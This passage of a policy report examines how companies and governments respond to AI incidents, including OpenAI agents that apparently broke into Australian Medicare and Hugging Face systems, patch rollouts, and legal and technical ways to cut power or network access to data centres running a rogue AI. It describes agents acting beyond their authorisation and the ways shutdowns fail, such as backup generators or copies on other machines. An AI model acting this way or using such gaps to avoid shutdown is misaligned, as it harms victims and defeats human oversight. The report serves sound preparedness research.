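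The Australian government complained more about the delay than about the damage. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also objected that OpenAI had written to a public inbox (Gulf News, 2026, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*). He told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that Altman did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

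The complaint about the inbox is only partly fair. OpenAI used an address that Services Australia had set up for reports of this kind, and the agency is responsible for reading what arrives there. But a company whose model has broken into a government server should do more to reach the agency than a member of the public reporting a tip. OpenAI could have phoned the agency or the Signals Directorate, and it could have tried again when nobody replied for days.

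OpenAI apologised on 28 September, writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had not been authorised to access the websites and that it should have handled its response better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then called the company constructive and open. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

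### Routine handling or emergency response?

The Medicare timings mostly show how a company and a government handle something that looks minor. OpenAI was dealing with a past intrusion into a statistics website, with no sign of stolen personal data. Services Australia had an email about a vulnerability, which large agencies receive routinely and which often turns out to be a false alarm. Neither had much reason to treat the matter as urgent. A report that an agent was copying patient records at that moment would surely have moved faster, so the timings don't show that Australia needs nine days to tell its prime minister about a national emergency.

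Some of the delays depend on how serious people think an incident is. OpenAI would probably not spend 29 days completing its investigation if lives were at risk, and Services Australia would not leave validation until Monday. The agency could alert the Prime Minister's office within minutes, since this takes only a telephone call. These three delays make up at least 36 of the 97 days.

Other delays would not shrink in a more serious incident, because they come before anyone knows how serious it is. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach because nobody was reviewing those runs, and it would have taken just as long to find a worse one in the same logs unless the victim noticed first. Likewise, an email about a catastrophe would have waited in the inbox for the same 36 hours as the one about a statistics portal if the sender had used the same address and not followed up by telephone.

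The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about a serious incident, because both companies treated it as one and worked quickly once they understood it. OpenAI took about a day to connect its 19 July alert to Hugging Face, and another day to tell the public. But the 27 June alert had looked routine too, and staff treated it that way. Responders did not begin to shut the evaluation down for good until three weeks later.

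## Repairing faulty software across millions of machines

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its own computers, but faulty software on other people's machines often can't be repaired from one place. In July 2024, a bad update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, fixed two critical flaws that AI-assisted audits had exposed. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes and PHP's maintainers took 71 days to produce their fix, but in both cases much of the repair work remained to be done.

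### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of intrusion. The company regularly sends it small files of rules for detecting new attacks, which install without the owner's approval. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a file whose rules needed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through, and the company sent it to every customer at once instead of trying it on a few first.

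CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27. Computers that had been switched off or offline until then were unaffected. The others crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again, usually before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file. Many had encrypted disks, so technicians also needed a separate 48-digit key for each of those, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that had crashed.

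If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. The job was manageable because thousands of organisations had their own technicians, who could work at the same time. That weekend, Microsoft also published a tool that ran the repair from a USB stick, though someone still had to carry the stick to each machine.

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of Windows computers running Falcon were online by 25 July, six days after the outage, and about 99 per cent by 29 July. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so owners had probably repaired a smaller share of the ones that did.

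### Airlines, hospitals and governments

American Airlines was flying almost normally the next day, and United recovered within about three days. Delta cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. The disruption continued after that work was done because the software that matches crews to flights could not keep up with the backlog. Delta had working computers and aircraft but did not know which pilots could fly them. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said Delta had turned down their offers of help. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued the company.

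Hospitals could postpone routine work and keep records on paper. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent appointments that Friday but kept its emergency departments open. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who were already scanning hospital networks from outside, found signs of disruption at about a third of some 2,200 American hospitals. Most affected services returned within hours, but some were down for more than two days. The researchers could not confirm that CrowdStrike's update caused each failure, and the company disputes their findings.

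Governments could do little to speed up the repair, because no legal obstacle was delaying it and no government had enough spare technicians to make a difference. Britain and Australia held emergency coordination meetings. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian government networks, passed on the repair instructions and warned that criminals were posing as helpers. The US transport department told airlines what they owed passengers and opened an investigation into Delta on 23 July.

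### How the PHP flaws came out

PHP runs on web servers and builds pages for visitors. In the more serious of the two flaws, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a specific moment could leave half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid. An attacker could use this to run programs on the server without logging in.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the main flaw |
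| 17 October | Someone tries to attack a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 26 October | CISA orders civilian federal agencies to install them |
| 29 October | The agencies' deadline |

A developer had seen the first signs of the main flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an audit funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why nobody repaired it then. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring many add-on developers to make changes. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and nobody had yet shown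 that an attacker could use the flaw. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

After the August reports showed that the flaw was dangerous, fixing it became the foundation's top priority, but the security team was still short of people. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. Since July it had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help the team check and group reports, but people still make every decision and work on every patch.

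A forum user who did not know about the restrictions accidentally broke the news embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP project then brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October. An earlier release would have left many users with no easy way to update, because the organisations that distribute PHP were still packaging the fix, according to Constantin (2026) in *A structural failure*. One volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

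The foundation says the software firm Chainguard published the fix in its own products early on 21 October, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions about this for *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

Secrecy had started to fail before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Somebody had therefore either heard about the flaw or found it independently.

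### Patching PHP

Many owners contained the danger before repairing the software. Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October, and *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many did so before the patches came out. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. A site that publishes news or opening hours can safely go offline or limit access within minutes. Other operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed.

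By 27 October, owners had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services visible on the internet, or about 24 per cent, according to the scanning company Censys, as quoted in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). The true share may have been higher, because some distributors repair an old version of PHP without changing its version number. *PHP2Shell* (sonic0002, 2026) gives the example of a fully patched Ubuntu system that still reports version 8.3.6.

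Many of the remaining servers had no official patch to install, because PHP's maintainers repaired only version 8.2 and later. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) found, in a scan the day before the release, that about 79 per cent of services with a known version were running an unsupported one. Greig cites a lower estimate from Cisco's security researchers, who thought that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Some distributors write their own fixes for old versions, but a small business with a website built in 2015 may not know that it needs one.

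The feared mass break-ins had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks, but on decoy servers he had made easy to break into. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

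Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. Fast patching can't explain why so little happened, since most of the servers Censys counted still appeared vulnerable. A better explanation is that the attack was hard to perform reliably on servers with different settings. But the security firm Trail of Bits said it had an unpublished version that worked on ordinary server configurations. If criminals had built one that week, they would have found millions of targets, so the owners who took their sites offline made a reasonable choice given what they knew.

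### What governments can order

American and European agencies issued warnings quickly, but private owners were not required to follow them. *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that on 21 October CISA urged all organisations to patch immediately, and the NSA (2026) recommended the same. CISA later advised anyone who could not update to take their PHP systems offline.

CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act, using emergency directives against a particular threat and binding operational directives that set standing rules. On Sunday 13 December 2020, after hackers had hidden a back door in the network software SolarWinds Orion, CISA directed agencies to disconnect it at once and report by noon on Monday. The law requires only a reasonably suspected threat, so CISA doesn't have to wait for proof of an attack.

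For PHP, CISA used a standing rule from 2021, which requires agencies to repair each flaw in CISA's public catalogue of exploited flaws by a set date. CISA added the two PHP flaws on the evening of 26 October, which set a deadline of 29 October without a new directive. But a flaw qualifies only once there is evidence of exploitation, which by CISA's definition includes failed attempts. The order therefore came five days after the fix, and the deadline fell eight days after it. With an emergency directive, CISA could have ordered the repair on 21 October, the day the fix came out.

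Deadlines seem to help. The security company Bitsight estimated in 2024 that organisations worldwide took a median of about six months to repair flaws in the catalogue, and that federal agencies were considerably more likely than others to meet CISA's deadlines. But agencies' own reports are not always reliable. In 2025, after an emergency directive about Cisco firewalls, CISA found that agencies had listed some devices as patched that were still running vulnerable versions. An agency also has to know what software it runs before it can comply, and Greig reports that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP.

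Some states can also order private companies to act. American transport regulators have issued binding cybersecurity directives to pipeline operators since 2021. Germany's cyber agency can order large internet providers to redirect traffic from infected devices. In December 2024 it used that power to cut off up to 30,000 devices, such as digital picture frames, from the criminals controlling them. The order did not remove the malicious software from the devices.

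### Deleting malicious code from private servers

American authorities have occasionally done the repair themselves. On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws that hackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. On many servers the hackers had left web shells, small programs that let them return. The patches fixed the flaws but did not remove existing web shells.

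On 9 April, 38 days after the patches, the Justice Department obtained a warrant from a federal court in Texas. The warrant allowed the FBI, for 14 days, to connect to listed servers across the United States through the hackers' web shells, copy each shell as evidence and order the server to delete it. On 13 April, four days later, the department announced that it had removed hundreds of shells. Officials had spent much of the previous five weeks urging owners to clean up their own servers. Most had done so, so the FBI had to enter far fewer private machines than it would have in March.

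The legal basis was a 2016 change to the federal rules on search warrants. It lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts when officials are investigating certain computer crimes. The FBI could delay telling the owners but had to make reasonable efforts to notify them. The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software, so an owner who did nothing could be hacked again. The warrant also could not authorise searches of servers abroad.

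The rule could also be harder to use in an AI incident, because it depends on a suspected crime and the relevant offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an AI agent left malicious code on thousands of servers without anyone's instruction, prosecutors might struggle to say whose crime they were investigating. They could perhaps start an investigation before they knew that, but no court has ruled on whether they can.

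The method has also been used only on a small scale. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI used a series of warrants to delete the spying program PlugX from about 4,258 American computers, as part of an operation led by French authorities. CrowdStrike's update disabled about 2,000 times as many machines.

### Two separate clocks

| Case | Time to produce the fix | Progress in installing it |
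| --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Over 97 per cent of machines online after 6 days |
| Exchange, 2021 | 56 days after the first private report | About 75 per cent patched after a week, 92 per cent patched or protected after 20 days |
| PHP, 2026 | 71 days after the August reports | About 24 per cent patched after 6 days |

The measurements differ in method, but that can't explain such a large gap between CrowdStrike and PHP. CrowdStrike's customers finished their repairs much sooner, even though the work was more laborious. A crashed computer stops its owner from working, whereas a vulnerable website looks the same as a safe one. Exchange falls in between, since the servers kept running but their owners knew that attacks were under way. Exchange users could also get the patch from a single supplier, while PHP reaches servers through many distributors and hosting companies.

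AI is likely to speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more than it speeds up installing those fixes. It also helps attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch repaired. Once a fix is published, attackers will therefore usually be able to exploit the flaw on neglected servers before the owners install it.

Automatic updates would help those owners most, but CrowdStrike's 2024 outage began with an automatic update. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If it had first sent the faulty one to 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release makes the other 99 per cent wait longer for protection. An hour's wait would have done little harm in 2024, but it could do a lot if attackers were already breaking into thousands of servers.

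## Cutting electricity or network access to a data centre

If an AI system is causing harm from a data centre whose operator can't or won't stop it, a government might try to cut off the building's electricity or internet connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines how American officials would go about this. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

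A utility can often disconnect a large customer within minutes. The delays come from finding the right building, establishing the legal authority to act, and waiting for backup generators to run out of fuel.

### The six steps

The Brown paper ranks the possible responses from the cheapest and most precise to the costliest and crudest.

| Step | Measure | Who acts | What could prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
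| 1 | Monitor the system and detect the problem | Developer, or the business using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
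| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Many companies must each act, under laws that are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system has computers abroad |

Private companies handle the first four steps. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures would remove the wait for on-call staff to decide, but only on machines OpenAI controls.

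Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which a government might need the sixth step. A medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building that rents space to many customers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments from them. The original developer can't stop it, because the licence gives it no control over the agent or the hardware. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

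Even here, cutting the power would rarely be the best choice. The landlord's staff could switch off one customer's machines and leave the rest running, whereas a utility would disconnect the whole building. The firm and the landlord would have strong reasons to cooperate once police told them what the agent was doing. The sixth step is useful only if they refuse, nobody can reach them, or the agent has compromised the systems they would use. The paper excludes AI systems that could re-establish themselves elsewhere before an order arrived, since disconnecting one building probably wouldn't stop them.

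### Finding the hardware

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. These include not knowing where the hardware is, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buildings that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Officials can find a huge training site from its electricity contract, but a few rented racks look like any other customer's. Billing records would identify them if officials knew which company to ask. OpenAI took until 29 July to find the last version of a model it was trying to shut down on its own systems, and a government would start with much less information.

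### Backup power

Data centres are built to survive a power cut. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Batteries take over the instant the supply falters and last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a heavy spinning flywheel, with a clutch that starts a diesel engine.

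Backup power has kept data centres running without the grid in at least three recent events, all in Virginia. The Brown paper cites two. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a component failed on a high-voltage line, and automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres switch to backup power after three such dips in a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, and most of it did not return for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) counts about 60 connection points, the largest using 85 megawatts.

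In February 2025 roughly 40 data centres did the same thing after another line malfunctioned. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reports that these centres had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes. The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, according to PJM, which operates the grid in all or parts of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C.

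These events are good evidence that backup power works on a large scale without anyone giving an order. They don't show how long backup power would last if a utility cut the supply and kept it off. In 2024 the sites' own controls disconnected them from the grid, and staff could reconnect them whenever they chose.

After a power cut, a data centre's backup generators can run for as long as they have fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so an 85-megawatt site would need about 21,000 litres an hour, or 510,000 litres a day, which is about 15 large tanker loads. Data centres commonly store enough for one to three days and have contracts for more. A government that cut the power would therefore also have to stop fuel deliveries, and might still wait days for the machines to shut down. A site built mainly for training may have less backup power, because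 its operator can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy.

Cutting off one data centre probably wouldn't endanger the grid. In July 2026, the grid operator PJM lost far more demand than a typical data centre uses, without warning, and brought supply and demand back within its limits nine minutes later.

Some new sites hardly need the grid. DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, describes a data centre with its own gas-fired plant, run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid* mentions another on-site plant proposed for the Stargate project in Abilene, Texas. To cut the power at such a site, officials would have to order the plant's operator or its gas supplier to act. Others in the government might also resist, since the Defense Department has called xAI's data centre critical to national security.

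### Five legal routes

American officials have several powers that might apply. The times below are rough estimates of how long it would take to issue an order, except for electricity, where they are actual figures from the summer of 2026.

| Route | Who may order what | Who must obey | Time to issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court order | A federal judge may forbid a harmful activity | The company responsible, and sometimes its suppliers | Hours to days |
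| Emergency electricity powers | The energy secretary may require generation, delivery or transmission of electricity | Grid operators, utilities, owners of generators | From the same day to about five days |
| Communications powers | The president may close wire communication facilities during war or a threat of war | Network companies | Hours, if the condition is met |
| Sanctions | The president may block property and transactions involving foreign interests | Anyone in the United States dealing with the target | Hours |
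| Defence production law | The president may give defence orders priority and allocate goods, services and facilities | American businesses | Days |

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. In June 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, obtained such an order against Pricewert, a hosting company that it accused of sheltering criminals. The order told the data centres and network companies serving Pricewert to cut it off, and they did within days. That precedent makes the fifth step look more practical than the Brown paper suggests. But the commission had prepared its case beforehand, and the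 lawsuit accused a company of deliberate wrongdoing.

A supplier that objects can take much longer. On 16 February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order. The government dropped the case 41 days later, after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

Police can also seize computers with a search warrant, which a judge can approve by telephone. Backup generators don't prevent this, because officers can switch the machines off and carry them away. However, a warrant requires evidence of a crime, which may be hard to show if nobody instructed the AI. Seizures can also disrupt other customers. In 2011, FBI agents looking for one customer's servers in Reston, Virginia, took equipment that many others were using and knocked unrelated websites offline.

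Electricity law is poorly suited to cutting off a data centre in an AI incident. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that nobody wrote the rules for a building whose computers might harm people thousands of miles away. The main emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, applies when demand jumps or electricity is short. It allows the energy secretary to require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, but doesn't mention cutting off a customer.

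Yet the government came close to using it that way in summer 2026. On 27 June PJM asked for authority to make large customers run their backup generators during a heatwave, and it had that authority by the evening of 2 July. It requested an extension on 3 July and got it the same day, as the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) records. According to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in the region, another order allowed PJM, as a last resort, to have power curtailed to data centres that had backup generation.

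Officials had been preparing since January, which helps to explain the speed. But the orders were meant to free electricity for other customers while the data centres kept working. The extension also exempted backup generators at hospitals, defence sites and emergency call centres. An administration could argue that an AI attack on power stations had created a shortage, and order electricity diverted from the data centre. That argument would be harder to make if an AI agent were stealing money from hospitals.

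A separate power, added in 2015, is better suited to an attack on the grid. If the president identifies a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can issue orders without notice or a hearing. The emergency must threaten the grid's reliability and involve a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a direct physical attack. Lawyers would have to decide whether an act by an AI system that nobody instructed counts as malicious.

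The communications power comes from section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close wire communication facilities only during a state or threat of war. Wire communication would presumably include the fibre-optic cables that serve data centres. No president has used section 706 to disconnect part of the internet.

Network companies can disconnect a customer on their own initiative, because their contracts usually let them drop one involved in abuse. In November 2008 two carriers disconnected McColo, a California hosting company, after a journalist showed them evidence that spammers were using it. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. A few days later McColo briefly got back online through a third carrier, so anyone disconnecting a site has to know about all its network connections.

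Sanctions can take effect the day the president or the Treasury names a target, and they would bar a landlord from serving a blocked customer. But the underlying law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, so it would work against a foreign company renting American computers but not against the American firm in the Brown paper's example. The Commerce Department's order against two Claude models in June 2026 had a similar limit, since it relied on export law and restricted only foreign users.

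The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting things made. In January 2001 the Clinton administration used it, with another statute, to make gas companies keep supplying a California utility. A government lawyer might argue that the Act's power to allocate facilities lets the government reserve a data centre for defence work and then leave it idle. That argument would be new, and officials would be making it during an emergency.

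A court order or warrant is therefore the best existing option against an American company. Colgan and colleagues say that proposals for new laws focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, relies on the AI company to disable or throttle its own systems, according to DW.

### Egypt and Iran

Some governments have disconnected whole countries from the internet, usually to suppress protests. Egypt did so shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011. Over about 15 minutes, the large internet providers withdrew, one after another, the routes that other networks used to reach them. The timing suggests that officials telephoned each company in turn. A few providers carried most of the traffic, and they depended on state licences. Vodafone said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

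One provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. The government restored access on 2 February, and most networks came back within about half an hour. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million over five days, excluding the longer-term harm to businesses that sold services abroad.

Iran took about a day to complete a similar shutdown in November 2019, because it had more networks to disconnect and wanted to keep some services running. A state company controls most of the country's international connections. Iran had also built a domestic network, so many banks, government offices and local websites kept working while most people lost access to the global internet for about a week. In January 2026 the government cut access again, this time within hours, and connectivity fell to around 1 per cent of normal. Restrictions lasted for weeks,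 and outside estimates put the losses at tens of millions of dollars a day. Some Iranians stayed online through smuggled satellite terminals, which the government tried to jam.

These cases show that a government can act within minutes or hours if it controls the few companies that carry nearly all traffic. The United States has thousands of networks with many separate links abroad, and their traffic does not pass through a central state-owned company.

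A national shutdown is also badly suited to stopping an AI system, because it cuts people off from information but leaves the computers running. Iran deliberately kept domestic networks running during its shutdown, so a program in one Iranian data centre could still have reached many machines in the country. Egypt's shutdown came closer to isolating computers from one another, but it isolated everyone else too. A government facing the Brown paper's hacking agent would do much less damage by disconnecting one building.

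### Drastic options on a global scale

Disconnecting one building, or even one country, would not be enough if a dangerous system were already running all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary study for RAND, considers three measures against such a system: a nuclear explosion high above the earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to fight the rogue system. Vermeer chose measures that one country might, in principle, carry out alone and quickly.

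A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power lines and electronics over a vast area. States with nuclear weapons and missiles could set one off within hours, but nobody knows how many modern computers would stop working. The best-known test, Starfish Prime in 1962, put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation later disabled several satellites. The pulse would also hit computers in hospitals and waterworks, not only those running the rogue system. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

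Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage but is harder to arrange. The internet consists of tens of thousands of independent networks whose operators agree among themselves how to pass on traffic, so no single authority can order them all to stop. One large country could disconnect its own networks and damage important shared services, but the other networks would keep working. A global shutdown would cause payments to fail and disrupt deliveries of food and medicine. Engineers trying to repair the damage would lose their usual means of communication.

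Specialised AI tools might do less harm, but somebody would have to build and test them in advance, and they would have to run on other people's machines without permission. A much simpler attempt went badly in August 2003, when someone released Welchia, a self-spreading program that removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and a US Navy network.

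None of these would be a dependable last resort. The pulse and the internet shutdown would cause enormous harm and might still fail, and nobody has shown that the specialised tools would work.

### Would officials wait for legal authority?

One objection to the Brown paper is that nobody would wait for a judge in an extreme emergency. Colgan and colleagues largely accept this, and chose a moderately dangerous system because people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilisation were at stake.

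Two cases give the reply some support. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no such power, but not until 55 days later. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration used electricity powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. A president willing to stretch the law that far to keep coal plants open would presumably do the same to stop an AI system that was attacking hospitals.

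American law also allows police to enter a building without a warrant when they reasonably believe that someone inside faces imminent serious injury. It is an open question whether this emergency exception would cover switching off a data centre to protect people hundreds of miles away.

But the president would need other people to carry out the order. A utility's managers might worry about lawsuits from every business in the building, much as insurers worried about claims over the swine flu vaccine in 1976. Many would obey a direct order from the White House anyway, but some would want their lawyers to read it first. A law protecting them from liability would save that time.

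Officials would also have to agree that the emergency was extreme enough to justify ignoring the law. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants playing the president's senior security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people probably would not press an off switch even if they had one. It cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which was reversed within five days. That dispute was about a company's leadership, not a public emergency, but it shows how much pressure people may face when they try to stop something valuable.

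The reply is therefore strongest when the catastrophe is obvious and its location is known. While the danger is still uncertain, officials are more likely to ask whether they have the authority to act, and that may be when disconnecting one building could still work. Ignoring the law would save the hours or days needed for a court order, but officials would still need to know which building to disconnect, and the generators would keep running until someone switched them off or they ran out of fuel.

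## Emergency plans and reporting rules now in force

A government responds faster if officials have already settled whom to call, who decides and what the law lets them order. Several governments have begun to make such arrangements for AI, but so far they have written more about how companies should prepare and report than about what officials should do when a report arrives, and they have rehearsed little of it.

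### American guidance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real organisations' systems. That October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

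The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. This excludes an agent hijacked through a hacker's hidden instructions, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies define near misses separately. In 2025 Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control, and asked for a shared definition. American agencies now have one, but they still lack a common severity scale. They ask each company to write its own criteria and scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

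Companies should build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent, and find every way it could copy a model's weights. They should hold drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. According to Johnson, companies should also have policies on when to take a model or test offline, and executives should help decide whether to pause or restart work once they know the risks. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI had to make that judgement without such a policy. The ninth practice is to notify the government, but a company that doesn't follow it breaks no rule.

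Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about preventing cyberattacks. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It also directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with a problem like the PHP flaws. But the order creates no duty to report an incident and no power to stop a model. When officials wanted two Claude models offline ten days after the signing, they had to use export law.

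The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The closest thing to a federal plan for an incident already doing serious damage is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. CISA issued a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. Matthews still describes the update as a draft in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. Under the plan, the FBI investigates and counters the threat, CISA helps the victims, and intelligence officials gather information, while a joint group coordinates them. The severity scale has six levels, from white for an unconfirmed or trivial incident to black for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the government's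 stability or American lives.

These roles suit an attack by criminals or a foreign state. It is less clear who would deal with an American developer whose agent had attacked a hospital without being told to. CISA (2024) warns that the plan is not, and could not be, a step-by-step manual, because every incident is different. That is fair for tactics, but a plan can still name the official who calls the developer and the lawyer who drafts the order. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that in November 2026 CISA gave its own staff guidance on major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

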